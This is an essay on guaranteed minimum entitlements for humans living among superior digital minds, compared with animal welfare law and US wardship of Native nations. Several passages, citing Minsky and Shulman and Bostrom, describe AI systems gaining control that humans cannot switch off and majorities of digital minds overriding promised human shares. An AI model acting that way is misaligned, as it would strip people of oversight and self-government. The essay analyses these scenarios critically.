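# Humans as Wards of Superior Minds: Lessons from Animal Welfare Law, Reservations and Trusteeship

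## What is a floor of human entitlements, and what is a ward?

A floor of human entitlements is a set of goods and protections that every human would keep, however strong the claims of other minds became. Writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence have proposed such floors for a future in which some machines think far better than people do and some may matter morally as much as people or more. The proposals mainly concern what humans would receive, such as resources, safety and care, and deal less with what humans would still decide. The closest thing to evidence about how life under a floor might go comes from older arrangements in which a stronger party undertook to care for a weaker one and also ran its affairs: animal welfare law, the reservations that the United States set up for Native nations, and the territories that outside powers governed in trust.

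The idea that humans might end up in the care of machines is much older than the proposals. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, and was wrong by at least decades. His remarks on dependence have held up better. The experts in the article expected governments to hand economic planning and military strategy to computers gradually, for speed and lower cost. Minsky pointed out that people could not then simply switch the computers off, because shutting down a system that runs a country's economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. Computers that got control might keep it permanently. "We would survive at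 their sufferance", he said, and with luck they might "decide to keep us as pets".

Forty-five years later, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the same prospect. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reported his remarks at a technology forum in Austin, Texas. Wozniak thought that robots would be in charge in hundreds of years and would treat people much as people treat dogs. He expected this to "turn out really good for humans", since machines clever enough to rule would understand that they had to preserve nature, including humans. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reported that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, to treat it as he would want to be treated. Around that time, Elon Musk made the same comparison, with Labradors, as a warning. Wozniak's optimism had limits or has since faded. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit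 concerned with the risks of powerful technology, lists him among the signatories of its October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence.

Wozniak's dog eats very well, but it chose neither the steak nor its owner. How good its care is and who makes the decisions are separate facts about its life. Minsky's remark is mostly about who decides, while Wozniak's is almost entirely about the quality of care. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues that the owner's control is enough to condemn the arrangement, however kind the owner is. Many people would dispute this.

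### Minds with stronger claims

Minsky's machines end up above humans because they are superior minds, meaning minds far more capable than any human. Capability alone does not settle whether a machine's interests count for as much as a person's, let alone more. That takes a separate argument, which starts from moral status, the standing of a being whose interests matter for its own sake. On most views a dog has moral status and a car does not, so someone who smashes a car may wrong its owner but not the car. A digital mind, one that runs on computer hardware, may have moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked what would follow if some digital minds had stronger claims than any human, and named two kinds of being that would have such claims.

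A super-beneficiary turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also run thousands of times faster than brains, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, or they might feel pleasures more intense than any brain can produce. The philosopher Robert Nozick had already imagined a creature that gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose. He called it a utility monster, a term Shulman and Bostrom avoid as pejorative.

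A super-patient is a being whose moral status is higher than a human's. If a super-patient and a human had exactly the same headache, the super-patient's would count for more, somewhat as many people think a human's headache counts for more than a mouse's. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible. Some hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it. Shelly Kagan, by contrast, holds that status depends on psychological capacities, which could presumably exceed those of humans. Much of the argument doesn't depend on super-patients, though. Digital minds with the same status as humans would have very strong claims if each of them gained much more from a given resource than a human would, or if there were enough of them.

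The argument relies heavily on numbers, perhaps too heavily. Shulman and Bostrom list fast copying among the ways to make super-beneficiaries, and one objection in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that a large population does not make any single member of it efficient. That seems correct, but a large population would strain equal sharing even without that efficiency. Suppose that a state fund pays a universal basic income of $10,000 a year to each of eight billion humans, and that 792 billion digital minds then arrive with an equal claim on it. If the fund does not grow, the payment drops to $100, on which a digital mind might live and a human could not. Dividing the money by how much good it does would be worse still for humans, because the price of one more day for a person might buy a digital mind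 a year. Under one person, one vote, the digital minds would also control the state, and with it (as Shulman and Bostrom note) transfer payments and the system of property rights.

The forum post also contains a reply to the worry about basic income. Many states pay disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and few call this unfair to everyone else. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more than digital minds. I think this is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it does not address how much the payments would cost.

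If digital minds can multiply faster than the economy grows, no rule of fair division can keep payments large enough to support a human unless someone limits the copying or reserves a share for humans that digital minds cannot claim.

A floor of human entitlements needs a justification, because declaring that humans come first has an ugly history. One defence is that communities favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom take this defence seriously, but they also ask whether discriminating against digital minds of equal status would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

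### The 0.01% proposal

Their way out is a compromise that people with very different moral views could accept in advance. They compare three policies:

- (A) humans get all resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries get all resources;
- (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, should find C about 99.99% as good as B. Ordinary humans might find C 90% or more as good as A, because an economy of digital minds would be so much richer than today's that even a tiny share of it would be enormous. Both groups therefore have reason to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of C. The compromise also hedges against moral error for anyone unsure which view is right.

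If total wealth grows a billionfold, 0.01% of it is 100,000 times today's total. If wealth grows less than ten thousandfold, the same share would leave humans as a group poorer than they are now.

The 90% figure is shakier. As the forum post points out, the argument for it is never spelled out. It presumably rests on diminishing returns: once people are very rich, more wealth adds little to their lives. The figure therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth improves a human life by the same amount, a common assumption in economics. In the billionfold case, policy A would bring humans nine of these improvements and policy C five, or about 56% of the gain. Wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10^40 before C reached 90%. If human well-being instead has a ceiling that people approach at a thousand times today's average wealth, C is practically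 as good as A. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Under either, protected humans would be extremely rich by present standards.

This sum leaves open who would run human affairs. It is the same whether the 0.01% is land and capital that humans own and manage under their own laws, or a budget that superior minds spend on humans' behalf, choosing the houses, the medicine and the schools. By the reasoning about votes above, the majority that promised humans their share would also have power over transfers and property, so it could break the promise. Shulman and Bostrom see the problem and suggest creating digital minds that want to keep the promise.

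### Three minimum levels

Control does appear in a later work. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, offer a long list of tentative claims that they are not ready to endorse confidently. One is that all of humanity should have a significant slice of the gains if things go well, and they give three minimum levels for that slice, with a case for each that they call plausible but weaker as the list goes on:

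- everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" development, that is, of becoming something beyond a present-day human;
- everybody has at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim on them;
- existing humanity controls a significant fraction, for example 10%, of accessible natural resources and wealth, with a broad distribution.

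Only the 10% level is explicitly about control. Superior minds could supply a fantastically good life to people who decided nothing beyond their own pastimes, although the offer of posthuman paths would give each person one very large choice. It is less clear whether the quadrillionth share includes control. Having a share usually means deciding what happens to it, but a child also has an inheritance that is held in trust. For eight billion people, the shares add up to 0.0008% of the total, roughly a twelfth of the 0.01% in policy C.

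The people who proposed these entitlements think the one that includes control has the weakest case. Its size may be the reason, since the 10% level is by far the largest of the three, and they do not consider a small share that humans would firmly control. Control over resources also differs from self-government, which is a group's power to make and change the rules for its own affairs. Humanity could own a tenth of the accessible universe and still live under laws that other minds wrote and could change, much as a shareholder with a tenth of a company can be outvoted by the holders of the rest.

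Another item on the list is a smaller example of the same gap. Bostrom and Shulman consider requiring humans to use special interfaces or "guardian AIs" for protection when they deal with extremely persuasive machines. This may well be wise, but a filter works as an assistant when the person using it can choose it and switch it off, and it becomes more like a keeper when a stronger party imposes it.

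### Wards and guardians

Shulman and Bostrom defend special protection for humans partly by analogy. They observe that most people think it acceptable to preserve and protect minorities whose support is expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The list is at least partly a joke, but it illustrates that hardly anyone believes every pound must go wherever it produces the most well-being.

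But the groups on the list live very differently. Most retired people run their own lives, and they vote on the governments that set their pensions. Many disabled people do the same and have campaigned hard for it, while courts put some others under guardians who decide for them. The Royal Family enjoys comfort and rank on terms that Parliament can change. White rhinos get armed protection but have no say over the reserve, the breeding programme or the budget. The analogy supports protecting humans but doesn't show which of these groups humans would resemble.

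"Ward" is the useful word for those at the rhinos' end of the range. A ward is someone whose affairs another party, the guardian, may lawfully decide while owing the ward care. An orphaned child with a court-appointed guardian is the ordinary case. A ward is better placed than one of Minsky's pets, who depend on their owners' tolerance, because a guardian has duties and wrongs the ward by neglecting them. A floor that held would therefore be a large improvement on luck, since it would turn a favour into an entitlement, but it would not by itself let the ward make any of the decisions the guardian now makes.

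This report therefore distinguishes two kinds of floor. A welfare floor guarantees only what humans receive, such as resources, health and safety. An agency-preserving floor also guarantees what humans decide, and their power to contest decisions that others make about them. The fantastically good life is a welfare floor, and so is the 0.01% unless somebody adds terms to it. The 10% is a partial step towards an agency-preserving floor, but only with respect to property.

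The two kinds of floor may look identical as long as guardian and ward agree. Suppose superior minds correctly conclude that the people of a coastal city would be safer and healthier inland. Under a welfare floor, the minds could move everyone into better houses and still meet all their obligations. Under an agency-preserving floor, the residents could refuse, or at least appeal to a body with the power to stop the move, even though some of them might drown if they stayed.

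The question is whether a floor would leave humans as wards, in the position of animals under welfare law or of peoples whom a stronger state governed for their own supposed good, and whether that would be so bad if the care were excellent. Part of the answer lies in the long record of how past guardians used their power to decide. But none of them was as wise or as kind as a superior mind might be, so the question is also an ethical one. If wardship is wrong even under a guardian like that, we still need to work out what a floor would have to contain and whether anything could hold far stronger minds to it.

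## What does animal welfare law guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A dog in England has some minimum legal protection. Parliament has listed its needs, an owner who neglects them commits a crime, and the police can take the dog away from an owner who lets it suffer. People wrote these rules for animals over which they have nearly complete power, and most of those people presumably meant well. The rules therefore give some idea of what a conscientious guardian promises when the ward has no say in it.

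### What an owner owes a dog

The UK's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which mainly covers England and Wales, defines an animal as "a vertebrate other than man". Ministers may add invertebrates if scientific evidence shows that they can feel pain or suffer. Protection thus depends on the capacity to suffer. Humans have that capacity, and only the words "other than man" exclude them.

It is an offence to cause an animal unnecessary physical or mental suffering, whether through violence or neglect. A prosecutor must prove that the accused knew, or ought to have known, that the animal would suffer. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence protects animals of a domesticated kind, including strays, and any others that people control or that are not living wild.

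A separate offence covers poor care, even where nobody can show that the animal suffered. Whoever is responsible for an animal must take reasonable steps to meet its needs, as far as good practice requires. Those needs include:

- a suitable environment;
- a suitable diet;
- being able to exhibit normal behaviour patterns;
- being housed with, or apart from, other animals;
- protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease.

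An owner is always responsible for an animal, and so is anyone temporarily in charge of it, such as a vet who keeps patients overnight. The penalty for poor care is a fine or less than a year in prison. An inspector can also send the keeper an improvement notice, which lists what to put right and by when, and nobody can prosecute over those failings until the deadline passes.

Local authorities can prosecute under the Act, and so can private citizens and charities, whose common-law right to do so it leaves intact. If a vet certifies that an animal is suffering or is likely to, an inspector or a constable may take it away. A magistrates' court can then order that the animal be treated, given to someone else, sold or killed. The owner has a right to be heard, if the court can reach him, and a right of appeal. Other people with a sufficient interest in the animal may also apply to the court.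 The Act names two considerations for the magistrates at this stage, protecting the animal's value and keeping expenses down.

These guarantees have large gaps. Neither offence covers killing an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner", so the owner of a healthy dog may have it painlessly put down because he is moving house. The Act does not apply to lawful experiments, which have their own statute, or to the normal course of fishing.

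### How suffering becomes necessary

Most of what the Act permits depends on the word "unnecessary". Under the Act, courts deciding whether suffering was unnecessary consider whether the accused could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, and whether he was following the relevant regulations, licence or code of practice. They also consider whether he had a legitimate purpose, such as protecting people or property, whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose, and whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have done the same.

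The explanatory notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, which Defra (the environment department) wrote and Parliament has not endorsed, give the example of a horse that suffers during riot control. A court may well find this suffering necessary, because the police were using the horse to protect people and property. The notes add that someone who complies with the regulations, a licence or a code will not normally commit an offence if suffering inevitably results.

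Suppose a farmer keeps pigs indoors, as densely as the regulations allow, and some of them develop sores. A court could ask whether he should have changed the bedding or called a vet sooner, and it might compare him with other competent farmers. It would not have to decide whether anyone needs pork, because it takes the human purpose as given and weighs the suffering against it. In practice, suffering counts as "necessary" if it is roughly no worse than what accepted ways of achieving that purpose cause.

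The duty of care works similarly, because courts must take account of any lawful purpose for which someone keeps the animal. Defra's notes explain that some lawful practices prevent a keeper from meeting every need on the list, and that courts must allow for this. A lawful purpose is only one factor, though, and not a complete defence. Codes of practice add detail but have little legal force. *UK Journal of Animal Law*'s *One Billion Crimes* (2023) notes that the regulations contain six pages of rules specific to pigs, while the code for pigs is 54 pages long. Breaking the regulations can be a crime, but breaking the code is only evidence that a crime may have taken place.

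Parliament rejects some purposes altogether, so a dogfight is unlawful however good the veterinary care. But the people who decide which purposes are lawful are also the ones who keep the animals, and they can change the law. If superior minds guaranteed humans freedom from unnecessary suffering, the value of the guarantee would depend heavily on whose purposes counted as legitimate.

### Rats that are not animals

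The U.S. Animal Welfare Act is in the Agriculture title of the U.S. Code (Title 7), yet its definition of "animal" excludes livestock and poultry raised for food or fibre. It also excludes horses not used in research, and birds, rats and mice bred for use in research.

The last exclusion is the strangest, because it covers the species that laboratories use most. Leary (2017), in *Who Says Rats and Mice Are Not “Animals”?*, an article for an anti-vivisection society, traces its history. The US Department of Agriculture had settled a case with a campaigning foundation by agreeing to start making rules for mice, rats and birds. In September 2001 the campaigners defeated an industry body's motion to dismiss the agreement. In May 2002 Congress changed the definition to exclude these animals. It also asked for a report on the effects of including them, with estimates of the extra cost to breeders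 and laboratories. Some laboratories do follow other federal guidelines or voluntary standards for them, so exclusion from this statute doesn't always leave them without oversight.

The U.S. Code requires minimum standards for the housing, feeding, ventilation and veterinary care of animals within the definition. It also requires exercise for dogs and surroundings that promote "the psychological well-being of primates". Laboratories must minimise pain, and scientists must consider alternatives to any procedure likely to cause it. However, a laboratory may withhold painkillers for as long as is scientifically necessary. The Secretary of Agriculture has almost no power over how scientists design experiments, and inspectors may not interrupt an experiment.

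Each laboratory must also have a committee that inspects its animals twice a year. The laboratory's own chief executive appoints the members, who must include a vet and at least one outsider. The outsider represents the community's interest in the proper care of animals, which is a sensible safeguard against callous scientists but cannot give the animals a voice of their own.

A law guaranteeing humans minimum protections would also have to define who counts as human. People who accepted Bostrom and Shulman's offer of posthuman development might no longer meet that definition, and the exclusion of mice shows how quickly a legislature can leave out a group once covering it looks expensive.

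### Does welfare law protect animals or their owners?

Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks the problem is ownership itself. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argued that because an animal is property, balancing its interests against its owner's means weighing a thing against a person, and the person nearly always wins. On his account, welfare law stops owners from inflicting suffering that serves no accepted use, but a rational owner would avoid most of that suffering anyway, since a bruised or sick animal is worth less. He concludes that better welfare laws won't fix this and that people should stop owning animals.

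Parts of the UK Act support the charge. It bans docking dogs' tails except for medical reasons, but exempts puppies that a vet certifies as likely to work in policing, the armed forces, rescue, pest control or shooting. An animal's usefulness can also increase its protection. Someone who injures a police dog on duty generally cannot argue in defence that he was protecting a person or property, though courts would consider that purpose if the dog were a pet.

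The philosopher Bernard Rollin, who helped shape the American laboratory rules of 1985, offers the best defence of welfare law. In *The Ascent of Apes* (1993), he agrees that animals are still legally property and that their protection is extremely weak, but he compares it with what came before. For about 150 years, the law had forbidden little except deliberate cruelty and had not covered research, although most animal suffering comes from ordinary farming and research by people with respectable motives. After 1985, scientists had to control animals' pain and let dogs exercise, at their own expense and inconvenience. A Swedish law of 1988 went further and gave cattle a right to graze, which confinement farmers had good commercial reasons to oppose.

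According to Rollin, the official in charge of enforcing the rule on primates asked the American Psychological Association to help him define psychological well-being in primates, and the association told him there was no such thing. He replied that there would be by January 1987, when the law took effect, whether or not the association helped.

Rollin's examples count against a strict version of Francione's claim, because they cost owners money that a purely self-interested owner would not have spent. Welfare law can evidently override the owner's convenience when enough other people care. But the animals' protection then depends on what those people happen to feel, which Rollin admits can be arbitrary. Dogs and primates got special treatment because people sympathise with them. Californians opposed mountain lion hunting until a film showed lions killing prey, after which concern for the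 lions dropped sharply. Rats, which are conscious and have natures of their own, arouse very little sympathy.

If humans had only a welfare floor, their protection would depend on which animal their guardians thought they most resembled. Wozniak hoped humans would be treated like pet dogs.

### Can an elephant go to court?

Nobody brings a case in the animal's name in any of these procedures. A prosecutor charges the keeper with a crime, and the animal is the subject of the evidence or sometimes part of it. Standing, the right to bring a case before a court, belongs to people and to bodies that the law counts as persons, such as companies.

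The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried to change this through habeas corpus, a procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Someone else can petition for a prisoner who cannot, so the procedure appeals to lawyers for animals. The group began with chimpanzees in New York. Ewasiuk's *Escape Routes* describes the case of Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees whom a state university used in research on movement. The group asked whether the university could lawfully hold them at all, without accusing it of breaking any welfare law or asking for better conditions.

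New York courts refused to grant chimpanzees habeas corpus. In the case of a chimpanzee named Tommy, appeal judges reasoned that society grants rights in exchange for duties, which a chimpanzee cannot accept. Ewasiuk thinks this misreads the philosophers of the social contract. He also gives the good counterexample of Lakhdar Boumediene, a foreigner held at Guantánamo Bay. The US Supreme Court recognised his right to habeas corpus, although it is hard to see what duties he had taken on towards the United States. Another court, in the case of a chimpanzee named Kiko, held that habeas corpus does not help a petitioner who only wants different conditions of confinement. That would matter to humans living among superior minds, who might have nowhere else to go and so would mostly complain about their conditions.

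Whoever held the chimpanzees decided what happened to them afterwards. The research centre that had received Hercules and Leo agreed to send all 220 of its chimpanzees to a sanctuary. Tommy reportedly went to a roadside zoo in Michigan after being sold.

The group's best-known client is Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against her by five votes to two. According to New York Appellate Digest (2022), the majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and cannot apply to her. The judges accepted that elephants are "intelligent beings deserving of proper care and compassion". They warned that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", because it would call into question the keeping of pets and the use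 of service animals and other working animals. The Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022) reports the zoo's position that she was well cared for and respected as a magnificent creature.

The majority's argument against Happy the elephant is awkward because it rests partly on how much her keepers would have to give up if she won. E&E News's *Happy the elephant loses legal bid for human rights* reports Judge Rowan Wilson's historical argument in dissent that lawyers had vigorously used habeas corpus on behalf of enslaved people when the law still counted them as property. Judge Jenny Rivera, also dissenting, called Happy's captivity "an affront to a civilized society". Russell and Mann (2022), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, say the core of both dissents is that autonomous beings should have access to the writ.

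The New York Court of Appeals refused to rehear the case in December 2022. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court, without dissent, rejected a petition for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. It held that the state's habeas statute covers only persons and that elephants are not persons, so the five had no standing, however remarkable they were. The Nonhuman Rights Project has called the New York dissents a tremendous victory, but that overstates their effect, because no elephant has benefited from them.

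Some people sympathetic to animals would not regret the outcome much. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. The Great Ape Project, a campaign that began in 1993, took the opposite view of humans' nearest relatives. According to Cavalieri's *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project*, it demanded rights to life, liberty and protection from severe pain. Welfare law offers a weak form of protection from severe pain, but no right to life or liberty.

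### From five freedoms to choices

The UK Act's list of needs goes back to a 1965 report on intensive farming by a government committee under Francis Brambell. The committee recommended that a farm animal should at least be able to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs. In 1979 Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council developed the idea into what became the Five Freedoms: freedom from hunger and thirst, from discomfort, from pain, injury and disease, and from fear and distress, and freedom to express normal behaviour. Only the last concerns what the animal does, while the others describe harms that a keeper should prevent.

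Experts did not always know what animals would prefer. The Brambell committee had advised against the fine wire mesh that some farmers used for the floors of hens' cages, but when Hughes and Black (1973) let hens choose, the birds preferred it to a heavier mesh.

In 1994 the New Zealand scientists David Mellor and Cam Reid proposed a different framework, the Five Domains. An assessor looks at an animal's nutrition, environment, health and behaviour, then infers how these affect a fifth domain, its mental state. Later versions counted good experiences as well as bad ones. By 2020 Mellor and his colleagues had made agency a prominent part of the framework, meaning an animal's pursuit of its own goals as it deals with its surroundings, other animals and people. One reason for the interest in agency is experimental evidence that animals do better when they can affect what happens to them.

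This goes considerably further than letting an animal stretch its limbs. A good zoo may now let an elephant choose between indoors and outdoors, or between company and solitude. But the keepers designed both options and treat her choices as evidence of how well she is doing, and she has no say in whether there should be a zoo.

### The statute in a human town

Suppose superior minds are the guardians of a town of 20,000 people and have copied the UK Act, deleting "other than man". They run the town conscientiously and meet every need the Act lists.

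| Need in the Act | What the guardians would provide | What the residents could not insist on |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable environment | Warm, safe, well-built homes | Staying when the guardians decide to move them |
| Suitable diet | Plentiful, healthy food | Eating or drinking what is bad for them |
| Normal behaviour patterns | Room for work, sport, worship and argument | That the argument should change anything |
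| Housing with, or apart from, others | Company, and distance from dangerous neighbours | Choosing whom they live with |
| Protection from pain, injury and disease | Excellent hospitals and very few accidents | Refusing treatment, or taking up climbing |

Many people, past and present, would gladly move to such a town. It would have no hunger and little violence, and anyone who neglected a resident could go to prison.

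The statute would also allow the guardians to kill residents painlessly, and to lower the standard of care to suit any lawful purpose they kept the town for, such as research or tourism. According to Defra's notes, the "treatment" a court may order for a seized animal includes castration. No resident would have a right to leave, although a guardian could release one after taking reasonable steps to ensure that he could fend for himself.

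Better drafting could remove most of this. The proposals for a human floor promise far more than the Animal Welfare Act does, and a decent version would forbid killing and drop the clause about lawful purposes. It could be as generous as Bostrom and Shulman's "fantastically good life". Even then, the right-hand column of the table would not change, because it lists decisions and the statute guarantees only conditions.

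Guardians would probably not have to let a human town govern itself under the Act, even if politics counts as normal human behaviour. People everywhere hold meetings, form factions and complain about whoever is in charge, but the Act protects an animal's ability to exhibit a behaviour, much as a zoo gives a captive predator something to chase. The guardians could satisfy it with a council chamber, regular elections and debates on motions that had no effect. If the residents saw through this and became miserable, the guardians might grant the council some real power, then withdraw it if the residents seemed happier without it.

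The main difference between the town and a kennel is that the town's residents could object in words. A dog cannot tell a magistrate that its walks are too short, so the court has little choice but to rely on vets and inspectors. The residents could say what they want and why, and could point out that the expert was wrong about the floor. They would also disagree with one another about what a good life requires, which dogs presumably do not. A monk and a mountaineer, for example, need different protections, and neither would accept a list written for the other.

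Under a copy of the Act, though, the guardians would treat a resident's complaint roughly as they would a horse's limp, as a sign of something to look into. For the complaint to count as a claim, somebody would have to be obliged to answer it, and a body other than the guardians would need the power to rule against them. The ability to speak does not guarantee either condition. The Native nations of the United States stated their wishes in treaties, petitions and lawsuits, and American judges still called them wards.

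## How did the United States govern Native nations as its wards?

When American judges first called Native nations wards, they meant it as a comparison. The Cherokee, whose country lay across Georgia and three neighbouring states, had governed themselves under a written constitution since 1827, and the United States had guaranteed their remaining land in a series of treaties. Georgia wanted the land, so its legislature made it a crime for the Cherokee to run their own government, posted an armed guard at the gold mines in Cherokee territory and arranged to distribute that territory among Georgians by lottery. When the Chief Justice of the United States allowed a condemned Cherokee man, Corn Tassel, to appeal, the state hanged him anyway. The Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia.

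In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), most of the Supreme Court's judges agreed that the Cherokee were a distinct political society, able to manage their own affairs. But only a foreign state could bring a suit of this kind, and Chief Justice John Marshall decided that the Cherokee were not one. They lived within the borders of the United States and had accepted its protection, and the Constitution mentions Indian tribes separately from foreign nations. He called them "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". The Court dismissed the suit without deciding whether Georgia had done anything wrong.

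The majority accepted that the Cherokee, unlike an orphaned child, could manage their own affairs. They resembled wards because a much stronger country surrounded them, claimed ultimate title to their land and barred other powers from dealing with them.

A year later the Court got a case it could hear. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living in Cherokee country without the state's permission. One Cherokee treaty gave the United States the right of "managing all their affairs, as they think proper", but in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) Marshall refused to read this as a surrender of self-government. The phrase came in an article about trade, and the chiefs had signed with marks, probably after listening to an interpreter. He thought it incredible that they had meant to give up their government in such an article. He held that a weak state could accept a stronger one's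 protection and remain a state, as some in Europe had done. On this view the guardian was to keep Georgia and its settlers out but had no general authority over the Cherokee's internal affairs.

The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* notes that the ruling later became the foundation of tribal sovereignty but did not protect the Cherokee from removal. In 1838 soldiers, many of them serving the Cherokee's guardian, the United States, forced most of the Cherokee to go west, and thousands died.

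### How a duty became a power

In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes and began to govern them by statute. The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch’s Lonely Quest to Fix Indian Law* describes the case that first showed the limits of this policy. Crow Dog, a Lakota man, killed a Lakota chief on tribal land. The tribal council made him compensate the chief's family, which settled the matter for the Lakota. Federal prosecutors also won a murder conviction, but in 1883 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned it because federal courts had no authority over a crime between members of a tribe. Congress responded with the Major Crimes Act of 1885, which gave federal courts that authority for seven crimes, from larceny to murder.

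The first challenge to the Act came from the Hoopa Valley reservation in California, where two Native men were accused of killing a third. The government defended the Act as a use of Congress's express constitutional power to regulate commerce with the Indian tribes. The judges rejected this argument, since murder is not commerce, and found almost nothing in the Constitution about the wider relationship, but they still upheld the Act. *United States v. Kagama* (1886) declares that the tribes "are the wards of the nation", dependent on it for food and political rights and hated by the white people around them. It largely blames the federal government's own conduct for their weakness, and says that from this weakness "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power".

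Marshall's comparison had become a legal status that gave the government authority over the tribes. A duty to protect people plausibly brings a power over whoever threatens them, so if white neighbours were the tribes' "deadliest enemies", in the opinion's words, the government needed power over those neighbours. It does not follow that the government needed power over killings within a tribe, which the Lakota council had recently shown it could handle. It is also odd for a guardian to gain authority from a weakness it caused. The ruling did keep the states out of tribal affairs, though, which had some value after what Georgia had done.

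The Court went much further in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). In an 1867 treaty, the United States had promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no sale of their shared reservation would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to divide the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest to the United States for $2 million. The government's agent on the reservation certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 enough. The agreement also gave the agent a share of the land, though Congress later removed that clause. When the Senate asked the Interior Department for its own figures, a payment roll showed 639 men aged 21 or over, so the commissioners were 23 signatures short.

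Kiowa, Comanche and Apache men said that the interpreters had misled them, including by promising $2.50 an acre when the real price was about a dollar. In October 1899 a general council of 571 men sent Congress a petition against the agreement. They wrote that the climate made crops uncertain, so anyone living there would have to depend on cattle, and the plots were too small to graze enough of them. Congress did set aside 480,000 acres as common pasture. It then enacted the rest of the agreement in 1900, as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. The President opened the land to settlers in August 1901, before the appeals were over, and more than 50,000 people moved in.

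The judges ruled against Lone Wolf without examining the signatures. They reasoned that enforcing the three-quarters rule would limit Congress's authority over "the care and protection of the Indians" and leave it helpless in an emergency, though they did not identify one. They held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe when it thought this best for the country and the tribe, and that its decision was final. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith", said it could not look into Congress's motives, and regarded the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment". It told anyone who felt injured to appeal to Congress.

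Lawyers call this plenary power, meaning power over a people that can be used without their consent and with little or no review by courts. The Court had some precedent, because Congress can also override treaties with foreign countries. But a foreign country whose treaty Congress breaks still has its own territory and army, and can usually find other allies. The Kiowa could only petition the legislature that had broken the promise. That promise was meant to restrain the guardian, so it offered little protection if the guardian could set it aside in the name of care.

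### Life under an agent

By the late nineteenth century, most Native people in the United States lived on reservations supervised by federal agents. The agent distributed food, ran the police and handled much of the residents' money. The food was often payment for land they had given up by treaty, but with the bison nearly gone, many families could not live without it. Officials could therefore punish people without a trial by withholding rations. In 1876 Congress told the Sioux that it would stop funding their rations unless they gave up the Black Hills. About a tenth of the adult men signed, although their treaty required three quarters, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

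In 1883 the Interior Department issued a Code of Indian Offenses, which banned the sun dance and other ceremonies, plural marriage and much of what healers did. Anyone who took part in a banned dance could lose up to ten days' rations for a first offence. Congress had not voted for the code, and the government's reservation agents had great influence over the choice of judges for the courts that enforced it. A federal judge in Oregon upheld these courts in *United States v. Clapox* (1888), after some men on the Umatilla reservation broke a woman out of the agency jail, where she was awaiting trial for adultery. He wrote that a reservation was "in the nature of a school" and that its courts were educational and disciplinary instruments of a guardian.

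Native children went to schools that were often far from home. In 1893 Congress allowed the Interior Department to withhold rations from parents whose children did not attend, and in 1895 the army held nineteen Hopi men on Alcatraz, partly for resisting the schools. The founder of the best-known school, at Carlisle in Pennsylvania, wanted to "kill the Indian" in each pupil and "save the man". The State Bar of Montana's *2023 US Supreme Court decisions impacting Indian Country* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted this slogan in 2023 to show how the government had understood its duty. An Interior Department investigation concluded in 2024 that at least 973 children had died in the federal boarding schools, and President Biden apologised that October.

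The Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša (1900), in *The School Days of an Indian Girl*, described her first days at a Quaker school in Indiana. Her mother had taught her that only mourners wore short hair and only cowards had their hair cut by an enemy, so she hid under a bed when she heard that the staff meant to cut hers. They dragged her out, tied her to a chair and cut off her braids, presumably thinking that they were being kind. She minded most that nobody reasoned with her, as her mother would have done, and she felt that she was "only one of many little animals driven by a herder".

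The Dawes Act of 1887 brought the largest change, and many of its supporters sincerely believed that private farms would rescue Native people from poverty. The Act let the President divide a reservation into allotments, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and less for others. The United States would hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. The government could also buy the remaining land for settlers. In 1880, a minority of the House committee on Indian affairs had written that the real aim of an earlier bill was to get at the land.

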